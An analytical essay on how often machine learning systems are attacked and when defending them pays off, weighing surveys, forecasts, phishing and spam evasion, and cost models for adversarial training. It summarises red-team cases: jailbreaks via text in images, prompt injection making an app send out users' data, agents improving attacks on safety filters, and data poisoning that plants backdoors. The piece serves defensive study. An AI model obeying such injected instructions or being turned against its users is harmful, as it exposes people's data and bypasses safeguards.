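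Companies also keep quiet about attacks they do notice. In HiddenLayer's second survey, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation. In the 2026 survey, 53% had withheld a report for fear of a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. Both figures are the share of organisations that kept back at least one breach, not the share of breaches kept secret. Pustozerova and colleagues add that companies may fear exposing intellectual property, and that the EU's AI Act requires reporting only when an attack causes harm.

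Public databases miss attacks that victims don't notice or don't disclose, while anonymous surveys can capture some of the undisclosed ones. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in a year, and victims notice 100 of them and make 50 of those public. A public database will then contain at most 50 attacks. An anonymous survey can also find the 50 that victims noticed but kept private, but neither source can include the 900 that nobody noticed. So the scarcity of attacks in public databases is weak evidence that they are rare, and their scarcity in the anonymous survey by Grosse and colleagues is better evidence but far from conclusive.

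Not all unseen attacks would matter to a company's budget. Many will have failed or done no harm, and companies tend to notice very large losses. The more worrying cases are those where a company sees a steady loss but doesn't know its cause. For example, a bank might write off a certain amount of fraud each year without asking how much of it came from people who had learned to evade its fraud-detection model.

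### How the old forecasts turned out

The most quoted forecast, from Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), was that 30% of all "AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples (inputs altered to make a model err). Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (October 2020) quoted the forecast and reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over the previous four years. Shortly after the forecast period ended, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described cyberattacks on machine learning as "not common today".

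Gartner's 30% forecast was about the share of attacks, not their number. Grosse and colleagues could classify 15 of the incidents that their respondents described, and five of those, or a third, were poisoning or evasion. By that measure the forecast was about right, even though only 3.6% of respondents had seen such an attack. But if "AI cyberattacks" also covers criminals who use AI to write phishing emails, which Gartner discusses on the same page, 30% was almost certainly far too high. Because the term is undefined, the forecast is no use for setting a budget.

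The number nevertheless continued to circulate after its deadline. VentureBeat repeated it without the 2022 date, as if it were still a prediction, and SC Media presented it as one of the leading findings of an October 2022 Gartner report. Grosse and colleagues mention another early expectation, from a 2021 study by Mirsky and colleagues, that attackers would start using AI offensively within 12 months, but found no support for it in their own survey.

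Gartner now expects the share of generative AI applications with a major incident to rise from 3% in 2025 to 15% in 2029. This forecast is better in one respect, because it gives a rate for a defined group and period. But nobody will be able to check it unless Gartner also defines "major".

### Is this unusual for software?

Ordinary software, like machine learning, has many known weaknesses but comparatively few attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 software flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws added to the CVE list in that period. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. For 2025, CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 new ones, or about 1%.

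The 1.4% is the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones, so it only approximates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw. Some of the 495 exploited flaws were already public before 2026, and attackers may yet exploit some of the new ones, since evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and it peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. The recent fall came mostly from a rise in published flaws, which grew by 45% from the previous six months, while exploited flaws grew by 10%.

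We should therefore expect researchers to know many more ways to attack a model than criminals have used, and this gap alone doesn't show that the research is irrelevant. Most people would agree that companies should keep updating their software even though attackers ignore about 99% of flaws, since one exploited flaw can expose thousands of companies. For the same reason, nobody can use the 1.4% to estimate a particular company's chance of being attacked. The comparison does support selective defence, in which a company first fixes the weaknesses that attackers actually use.

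That strategy depends on knowing which flaws attackers use, and this is much better known for ordinary software than for machine learning. In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were each the first to report that some flaw was being exploited. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable computers as decoys and records who attacks them, and its decoys were attacked through 61 of the 495 flaws. The owner of a decoy knows how many machines are exposed and for how long, which incident lists don't show. Security researchers could do the same with decoy models, although they would still have to recognise attacks that look like normal use.

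VulnCheck's data also show that attackers have become interested in AI products. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in such products for the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) appears to list 14 for all of 2025. The decoys recorded attacks on ten of the 28. Intruders got into LangFlow, a tool for building applications around language models, through software flaws, without needing to fool a model. They then collected passwords and access keys and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

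## Why do attackers prefer simple methods?

Most documented attackers, like the intruders who broke into LangFlow, have used the easiest method that works, which is rarely the kind that academics study. The best-known case for this view is Apruzzese and colleagues' paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". If they are right, a company might sensibly ignore optimised attacks. Whether that remains sensible depends on why attackers prefer simple methods, because some of the reasons may not last.

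### What a gradient offers

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a model multiplies the brightness of each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. If someone changes every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel pushes the score. Someone who has it can make all the effects add up, which moves the score by

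10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

The effect is 100 times larger, though the changes are just as hard to see. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they respond to small changes in roughly the same way. The earliest methods took a single step in the gradient's direction. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) explains that later methods take many small steps and work better.

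Gradient-based attacks suit researchers, who want to test the worst case and usually trained the model themselves. Criminals rarely have the model's parameters and seldom need their changes to an input to be invisible. For example, a phisher can use a slightly blurred bank logo as long as the victim still types in a password.

### What phishers do

Apruzzese and colleagues found a handful of reports in the AI Incident Database, but this is weak evidence because many submitters are journalists and users, who are unlikely to call a blurred logo "evasion". The researchers therefore also looked at the records of a security company whose detector uses several image models to recognise phishing pages.

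In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The other pages they inspected were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

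The 100 candidate pages relied on tricks that phishers have used for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or logo altogether, and many combined several tricks.

This is the best direct evidence for the title's claim, but the researchers looked only at pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. An optimised attack that fully succeeded would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the researchers would never have seen it. The study therefore shows what partly successful attackers do, and the most successful ones could be different. Apruzzese and colleagues don't raise this problem, though they end their paper by allowing that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but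 we cannot prove it yet".

A later study helps explain why old tricks are enough. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) trained four common types of model on a public set of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. The models were 93% to 97% accurate. The researchers then scored every possible edit by the effort it would take. A change that a phisher could make within a day scored one, and a change that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, scored four. For each phishing page that a model had caught, they computed the set of edits with the lowest total score that would get the page past the model.

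The median cost was two units for all four models, and about 80% or more of the edits affected just three features. Most phishing campaigns end within three days, so phishers have no time for slow changes and, based on these figures, little need for them.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing features rather than on the type of model. They prove that if a share α of the caught pages can escape through a single edit of the lowest possible cost, then the cost of escape equals that minimum for at least a share α of the pages. This is true almost by definition, and α depends on the model. A model trained to give little weight to the three low-cost features would have a smaller α, but none of the four models was trained to resist attack. The result therefore shows that switching between ordinary models doesn't help, but leaves open whether a robust model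 would.

### Several layers to beat

In research papers the attacker usually faces one model that reads the content and immediately gives a verdict. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook actually fights spam. A post has to pass four layers:

- Automation: is a script or bot doing this?
- Access: is the account fake or stolen, or did it get its permissions dishonestly?
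- Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user, for example in how fast it posts?
- Application: is the content itself forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

The content models that academics tend to attack are mostly in the last layer. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. Professional spammers also find it hard to look normal. Each post earns very little, so they have to send a great many, and the first three layers are meant to detect that volume.

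A made-up example shows how this affects the attacker's choice. Suppose each layer independently stops 80% of spam. Of a million posts, 1,600 get through all four. A perfect optimised attack on the content model would raise this to 8,000. But so would a perfect way around any other layer, such as a supply of stolen accounts, and that would work for every kind of spam. The spammer will start with whichever layer is cheapest to beat, and it is unlikely to be the one that requires a knowledge of calculus. (The real layers share information, so they aren't independent, and Facebook's figures for each layer are not public.)

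The same reasoning explains part of the disagreement between researchers and companies. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that if someone used most published attacks "at scale", his company would block them within a few hours. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the imagined attacker in academic papers is often subtle and has a single target. Berlin could be right about mass crime, but that wouldn't answer the researchers' concern, because blocking an attack after a few hours is too late if the attacker needed to succeed only once.

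### What an attack costs

Academics often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the model. An evasion contest in 2021 showed that this can mislead. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages to alter so that they would look the same in a browser but get past seven detectors. Contestants could see each detector's score, which most phishers can't. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

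| Place | Queries | Method | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Expert knowledge of web pages, two people | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Not published | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Expert knowledge of web pages, one person | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Apparently automated | Day 42 |

The winning team's attack used the fewest queries but may have taken the most labour. Its two members could have spent 84 person-days on it over 42 days, against at most 12 for the person who came third. That probably exaggerates the difference, because the winners waited to see how others did. They had first planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leaders had needed.

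All four teams in the contest achieved the same perfect score, and expertise won because the rules penalised queries, so the result doesn't show that expertise beats automation, as is sometimes claimed. Suppose that an expert's 12 days of work are worth $4,800 and that setting up the automated attack takes $800 of labour. The automated attack saves $4,000 but uses 9,374 more queries than the third team's, so it is cheaper whenever a query costs less than about 43 cents. Queries are free in a contest, but an attacker who sent thousands of rapid queries to Facebook would probably lose many accounts. A company can therefore make optimised attacks more expensive without changing its model, by charging for queries, limiting them or tying them to a verified identity.

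Simple methods can also defeat a carefully designed defence. In a 2020 contest for malware detectors, the winning defence combined several kinds of detection and was built to withstand repeated queries from attackers. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. Even so, the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

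### What researchers assume

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 88 (5.7%) were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Much of the field publishes at machine learning conferences instead, so this review doesn't cover all of it. But one would most expect to find papers that consider realistic attackers at security conferences.

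Of the 88 papers, 78 tested only neural networks. Many companies use other models, such as decision trees, which often work better on tables of business data and may have no gradient to compute. Nearly two thirds of the papers used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 80% attacked models the researchers had built themselves, and none attacked a real "invisible" system, where outsiders can't see what the model decided.

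Just over a quarter of the papers didn't mention cost at all, and only three gave a cost in money. One attack used light projectors, some of which sell for a few hundred dollars. The other two copied models with a few dollars' worth of queries. Three papers are weak evidence, but they suggest that the cost of computing optimised attacks isn't why they're rare. Berlin likewise argued that the costly part is the engineering around the attack.

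Attackers may also prefer simple methods because they lack the access that more complex ones require. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a 2023 survey in which Kathrin Grosse and three colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. The table gives the main answers, and the remaining respondents gave another answer or none.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
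|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

All six attacks the researchers considered were possible against some of these systems, but often not in the form that academics study. White-box evasion, which requires the model itself, was possible in only 4.1% of cases, and black-box evasion in 34.6%. A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to anything. Those companies have good reason not to worry about outsiders, which supports the many practitioners in the earlier surveys who dismissed attacks because nobody could reach their systems.

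The researchers also found a mismatch between the number of queries that published attacks need and the number that respondents allow. In eight of 11 black-box evasion papers, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. Most of those who allowed queries permitted either fewer than 100 (15.5%) or an unlimited number (15.6%). This mismatch is only partly reassuring, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and 24.1% of all respondents allowed more than 1,000.

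Poisoning shows a similar gap. Most papers in the survey's comparison altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but practitioners tended to get either none or a large share of their training data from public sources. An attack that needs to alter 10% of the data is therefore infeasible at some companies but could be feasible at others. Even a small public share may be enough, since 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in the language models that Souly and colleagues trained.

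The restrictions on access look less dependable given that practitioners who knew more about AI security were no more likely to work on systems with restricted access. Most of these companies seem to have closed their models for business reasons, and could open them for business reasons too. The survey excluded people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about applications built on language models, where users usually need to be able to type to the model.

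*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical in network intrusion detection because outsiders can neither see the detector's gradients nor query it. That seems right for a detector inside a company's network. The paper also claims that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no independent evidence.

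### What Microsoft's red team found

Language models are much easier to reach, and simple methods work on them too. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For example, one model that could read images usually refused harmful requests when the team typed them, but often complied when the same text appeared in a picture. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and handwritten ones circulate on internet forums much more widely than ones generated by algorithms.

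The most effective attacks combined weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one operation, the team used handwritten prompt injections to discover an application's internal functions and then to make it run a script that sent out users' private data. In another, the team didn't need the model because a video-processing service used an outdated component with a well-known kind of flaw. An attacker could have reached internal resources by uploading a malicious file. The service's operators updated the component and isolated it from the network, as they would have done for any software.

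These findings agree with Anderson (2021), *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, which reported that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine learning systems in an earlier Microsoft exercise. But the sources aren't fully independent, so their agreement counts for less. Hyrum Anderson later co-wrote the paper with Apruzzese, and Bullwinkel and colleagues quote that paper in support of their own lesson on gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't report how often each method succeeded, so their comparison depends on the team's judgement. That judgement is worth a good deal because the team has attacked over 100 products, but nobody else can check it.

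### Success rates and attack rates

A red team's results are easy to misread as a measure of danger. If a red team gets into nine products out of ten, a manager may conclude that the company's risk is 90%. But the team was paid to attack all ten. The number of successful attacks that a company should expect in a year is

A × s,

where A is the number of attempts and s is the share that succeed. A red team estimates s for skilled attackers and tells us nothing about A. With s = 90% and one attempt in a hundred years, the company should expect 0.009 successful attacks a year. With s = 1% and 10,000 attempts, it should expect 100. A low success rate is therefore no comfort to a company that spammers attack all day, and a high one may not matter to a company that nobody wants to attack.

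Even s is less reliable than it appears. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between rates that measure different things. For example, the rates may be based on different numbers of tries. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so one team could report 5% and another 40% for the same attack on the same model.

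The two quantities are also connected, since attackers will try more often if attacks succeed more often or take less money or effort. A red team's report can therefore provide some evidence about A. If the team broke into a payment system in an afternoon with a trick anyone could copy, the company should expect others to try, but it probably shouldn't if the attack took four specialists a month and gained nothing of value.

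### Unnecessary is not the same as harmless

An attacker who wants to make money will prefer the method with the highest value of

s × V − C,

where V is the value of a success and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a simple trick works 10% of the time and costs $1, while an optimised attack works 90% of the time and costs $500. If a success is worth $100, the simple trick earns $9 per attempt on average, and the optimised attack loses $410.

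If a success is worth $10,000, an attacker who can keep trying will still choose the trick, even though the optimised attack has a higher average gain per attempt ($8,500 against $999). Thirty attempts at the trick cost at most $30 and have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Optimised attacks therefore make most sense where the prize is large and the attacker gets only a few tries. Examples might be an identity check that locks the account after three failures, or a malware detector at a company that a foreign intelligence service wants to enter unnoticed.

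Attackers don't need optimised attacks at present because simple ones succeed. That doesn't show that models would withstand optimised attacks, and it is a sign of poor security, since a system that a blurred logo can fool is hardly safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise argue that most models are so easy to jailbreak that attackers have no reason to use anything better. If companies block the easy methods, some attackers will give up, but those with the most to gain may move on to optimised attacks. Companies therefore have good reason to deal with simple attacks first, but not to ignore optimised ones permanently.

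The slogan about gradients also rules out fewer attacks than people tend to assume. An attacker without a gradient can make random changes, keep the ones that help and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the slogan by assuming an attacker who does this, in an attack that otherwise works like the gradient-based one. It takes more tries than the gradient-based attack, but it is still an optimised attack. A spammer who automatically tests thousands of variations and sends the ones that get through is doing the same thing.

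### Does AI remove the cost advantage?

Until recently, an optimised attack required somebody who understood the research. In early 2025, AI agents could do only part of that person's work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break published defences for image models, given the paper and code for each. The best agent broke 21% of them. Another broke 75% of simplified versions written for students but only 13% of the real defences, mostly because researchers' code is messy.

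A year later, agents were improving on the researchers' own attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents such as Claude Code received more than 30 existing attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones, then worked through about 100 versions on their own. Against a safety filter that OpenAI had released openly, the best existing algorithm got 48% of harmful requests through, and the best new one got 80%. Against the other main target, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. The agents mostly recombined and tuned earlier ideas, and did much worse without the library of old attacks. That limitation offers little protection, since the old attacks are public and the researchers released the new ones too.

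Computing power is not much of an obstacle either. Each attack on the filter had a budget of 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 17 minutes, which would cost less than a dollar at a hypothetical rental price of $3 an hour. Each attack on the larger model would cost about $3.

Access is still an obstacle, because all of these attacks need the model's parameters. In *Claudini*, the agents developed some of the algorithms on unrelated models. The algorithms carried over to the target, but the attacker still had to run them on it to find text that would work. For a company whose model is private, readily available expertise therefore changes less than the success rates suggest, though the attacker can still estimate gradients from queries or attack a copy.

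A company that uses an openly released model has much less protection. An attacker who learns which filter the company uses can download the same one and test attacks on it for as long as he likes without querying the company's system, so limits on queries and accounts won't reveal the preparation. Almost half of the 271 practitioners said they fine-tuned models from third parties, and where the original is public, the attacker can at least practise on a closely related model. In these cases AI has removed most of what attackers saved by using simple methods, but they still have to get past the rest of the system.

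AI also makes simple attacks cheaper. Microsoft's red team released PyRIT, a free tool that can rewrite a prompt in many ways, send the versions to a model and score the replies. The team warns that attackers can use such tools as well as testers. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses AI to search for weaknesses in commercial agents. If the cost of an optimised attack falls from $500 to $5 while the cost of a simple trick falls from $1 to a cent, a criminal with unlimited tries will still choose the trick, and will use it more often. The clearest change is for attackers who get only a few tries at a valuable target, because they can now afford an optimised attack without hiring an expert.

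## When is it worth paying to defend a model?

A company that expects optimised attacks can train a robust model, usually by adversarial training. At each step an algorithm attacks the current model, and the model then learns from the altered inputs together with their correct labels. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average over the training data of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), for all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

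where L measures the model's error. The model learns to cope with the worst small change to each input, but it usually gets slightly worse at unaltered inputs. The company therefore pays for the defence whenever an honest customer gets a wrong answer that the ordinary model would have got right.

The strongest argument against paying for a defense comes from a cost model by Raff and colleagues, which compares the errors a robust model prevents with the errors it adds.

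### The break-even point

The cost model needs four quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust.
- r is the cost of an error caused by an attack, divided by the cost of an ordinary error.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. They also assume that an attack on the robust model has no special effect, so the robust model gets it right as often as any other input. If an ordinary error costs one unit, the expected cost per input is

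ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + pr

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + pr(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and cancelling what they share gives

pr(A − z) = (1 − p)z.

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

z = prA / (1 − p + pr).

(This follows from the first equation in the paper. The simplified version printed below it omits a z and gives wrong answers when the two kinds of error differ in cost.) The table shows the result for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

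| Share of inputs that are attacks (p) | Cost ratio (r) | Accuracy a robust model may lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 | About 48 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 0.94 points |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | About 48 points |

Raff and colleagues work through only the first row, where the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models lose so little accuracy, so they recommend that most companies not build one. But in that row, an attack costs no more than an honest mistake, an assumption they call unrealistic. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court may make him, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. When an attack costs 100 times as much as an honest mistake, the company should accept a robust model that has lost half its accuracy if every attacker can fool the ordinary one.

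So the algebra alone doesn't justify neglect. When attacks are rare, whether a defence is worth paying for depends almost entirely on the product of p and r, and the case for neglect assumes that this product is small. Raff and colleagues also argue that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and that the robust model will then be too inaccurate to use. Their equation implies the opposite, since the acceptable loss rises with A.

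Companies could estimate r more easily than p. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) simulated attacks on models trained on a payment dataset and found that the attacker gained roughly $10 to $125 per attack, depending on the model. If wrongly refusing an honest payment costs a shop $1, and the shop loses what the attacker gains, r is roughly 10 to 125.

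### Adding the cost of training

A robust model also costs more to build. If the extra cost is D, an ordinary error costs c, and the model will make N predictions before the company replaces it, the robust model is worth building when

N × c × [pr(A − z) − (1 − p)z] > D.

For a model with A = 0.95, p = 0.01% and r = 100, robustness saves about $4,450 per million predictions if it lowers accuracy by half a point and an ordinary error costs $1. If the robust model cost an extra $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself after about 22 million predictions. A large payment company might make that many in a day, but a small lender never will.

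Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training step takes only about nine times as much computing with the usual method. But the best robust models are also larger and learn from far more data. The paper's best model, which sorts small pictures into the ten classes of the standard CIFAR-10 test set, needed 300 million synthetic images and over 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. So a company that wants the best available robustness could plausibly need hundreds of times as much computing as ordinary training takes.

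Even if defending a model multiplies its computing cost many times, the total can be affordable when the original cost is small. On a chip that performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for a hypothetical $3 an hour, 10^21 operations cost about $2,800. Adapting an existing model costs even less. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that full adversarial training of a medium-sized image model on CIFAR-10 takes about 4.9 hours on one consumer graphics card. For models of this size, the salary of someone who knows how to do this will far exceed the computing cost.

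The decision is different for large language models because their ordinary training is already so expensive. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that uses about 30% less computation per training step than a leading alternative but produces less robust models. Most companies buy their language models, so their suppliers decide whether to use adversarial training.

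### How much accuracy do robust models lose?

Papers on robust models usually report how accurate the model is with and without an attack, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing comparison for 186 robust image models. Set against ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. (A wider comparison that includes similar designs gives a range of 3.5 to 17.5 points. The upper figure is probably too high, because the reference accuracy for the best model on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 classes, appears to come from the much easier CIFAR-10.)

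These models also fall well short of the perfect robustness that the cost model assumes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images but only 75.3% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 classes, the best figures were 78.8% and 62.1%. Bunzel's newest models date from 2024, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested some models of the same generation in November 2026 and found similar results. One correctly classified 79.1% of ordinary images and 53.1% of attacked ones.

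We can correct the cost model for this. If the robust model gets a share R of attacked inputs right, the break-even condition becomes

prR = (1 − p)z.

The average robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's collection loses 8.5 points of clean accuracy and has R = 46.7%. If errors on attacks and on clean inputs cost the same, the model is worth using only when attacks make up more than about 15% of all inputs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar figure of about 17% for an influential early CIFAR-10 model. If an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as one on a clean input, the ImageNet threshold falls to about 0.18%, or one input in 550. Few companies outside security and fraud detection are likely to face optimised attacks that often.

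Spending more on computing would not help much. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. People also do no better than about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels, so some of the models' apparent errors are due to flaws in the test.

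Lost accuracy is also the main drawback of defending malware detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that one robust method took only 0.76 hours per update, while the strongest version of another lowered the detection rate by 10–16%. In *REPLICANT* (2026), adversarial training initially lowered detectors' F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, by an average of 3.1 or 5.6 points, depending on which attacks the training used. Training on the more varied attacks slightly improved how well most detectors handled new malware later, so a comparison at launch can overstate the long-run loss of accuracy.

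Whether a defense is worthwhile also depends on how strong an attack it is meant to stop. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested adversarial training on a model that was 99% accurate. Training against attackers who could change ten bytes of a file reduced accuracy to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. With a cost ratio of 100 and perfect protection, a two-point loss is worth accepting if at least one file in about 4,850 is an attack, and a nine-point loss if at least one in about 1,000 is.

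A robust model only helps against the attacks it was trained for. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that known defences give no guarantee against the most likely attacks, because real attackers need not keep their changes small. In the calculation, p should therefore count only attacks that the robust model would stop. The phishers who blurred logos and the fraudsters who wore masks mostly don't count, which considerably strengthens the case against robust training.

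### The table of nine combinations

Raff and colleagues apply their cost model to each combination of three groups of attacks and three levels of access, and give a verdict on all nine.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

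A "realistic" attack is one where the attacker could reasonably expect to succeed and a robust model would be an important defence. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company is negligent. A "solvable" attack has effective remedies that don't require a robust model, chiefly differential privacy. An "impractical" attack requires so much information that an attacker would find it too expensive. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool its cancer model could more easily alter the patient's record.

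The verdicts rest on rough values for p, z and the costs, such as "low", "medium" and "large", which Raff and colleagues say they inferred from "the scenario and our judgment". They put p at approximately zero in five of the nine combinations and conclude that the expected loss is also approximately zero, even though they rate the cost of a successful poisoning attack as large. This does not follow, because even a probability of 0.01% justifies giving up half the model's accuracy when the cost ratio is 10,000.

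The cost model also suits evasion much better than poisoning. In evasion, each attack is one input and causes one error, so it makes sense to ask what share of inputs are attacks. A poisoner may attack once, during training, and cause errors for as long as the company uses the model. The verdicts that poisoning is "unrealistic" are therefore opinions about how likely it is, with no added support from the equation.

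The white-box conclusions don't apply to a company that sells copies of its model or uses an openly released one, because outsiders have white-box access from the start.

Their advice on evasion is the most surprising. Their two "realistic" verdicts cover any company whose model takes inputs from the public, and they use that word for threats that call for a robust model. Yet they suggest that such companies might delay building one. This makes sense only if p is low enough or other measures can lower it enough.

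### Can a company treat p as fixed?

Nobody knows p for most systems. The expected costs in the model are proportional to p, so the right figure to use is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely value. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.001% and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The average is about 0.011%, and most of the defence's value comes from the unlikely bad case. With a cost ratio of 100, the average justifies losing about one point of accuracy, whereas the most likely value justifies losing less than a tenth of a point.

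Attackers also respond to what they can gain. In the analysis by Samsinger and colleagues, a rational attacker attacks when the chance of success is above

(C + F) / (V + F),

where C is the cost of an attempt, F is the penalty for failing and V is the value of a success. If an attempt costs $1, a success is worth $100 and failure has no penalty, attacking pays whenever more than 1% of attempts succeed. A robust model that cuts the success rate from 100% to 40% would stop many attacks but deter nobody. If each failure also cost the attacker a stolen account worth $100, the threshold would be about 50%, and attacking the robust model would no longer pay. The account check alone would not deter someone attacking an ordinary model that always fails, so a robust model and controls around it can be worth more together than separately.

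An attacker usually controls only a share of a model's inputs. Most of a bank's payments, for example, come from honest customers. Samsinger and colleagues think the attacker's share may realistically be as low as 1%, in which case a company whose two kinds of error cost the same should often keep the ordinary model whatever the attacker does. This conclusion is weaker when the costs are unequal. A company that starts using its model for larger payments raises both the cost of each fraud and the number of people who want to attempt one, so p and r tend to rise together.

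The average loss is also a poor guide when losses are rare and very large. A bank with thousands of small frauds a year can safely plan around their average cost. A smaller company with a 0.1% annual chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of only $50,000 a year, but it might not survive losing $50 million. It could sensibly pay more than $50,000 a year to remove the risk, just as people pay to insure their houses. The cost model also includes only losses that the company bears itself.

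Finally, the numbers change over time. Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models, attacks on the models "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". Their argument is therefore best read as a reason to postpone robust training, and a company that postpones it needs a way to tell when to begin.

### Cheaper measures

Raff and colleagues recommend several measures outside the model to lower p. To prevent poisoning, a company can sign its training data and keep an offline archive of trusted data. If someone corrupts the working copy, the company can restore the original. Putting hidden marks in the working copy may also let the company recognise stolen data.

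A company can reduce evasion by restricting who gets a prediction, for instance by requiring a credit card or a registered device, or by adding handwritten rules that an attacker would also have to satisfy. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, so they suggest that a system stop responding after several wrong inputs. They also noticed that objects designed to fool a camera worked in some video frames and failed in others, and this flicker could trigger an alarm.

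Restrictions also create friction for users, which Raff and colleagues admit but leave out of their equation. If requiring a card drives away 2% of a service's customers, the company may lose more than it would by using a robust model that is two percentage points less accurate. Restrictions cost least where customers already identify themselves, as at a bank, and most for a free public service.

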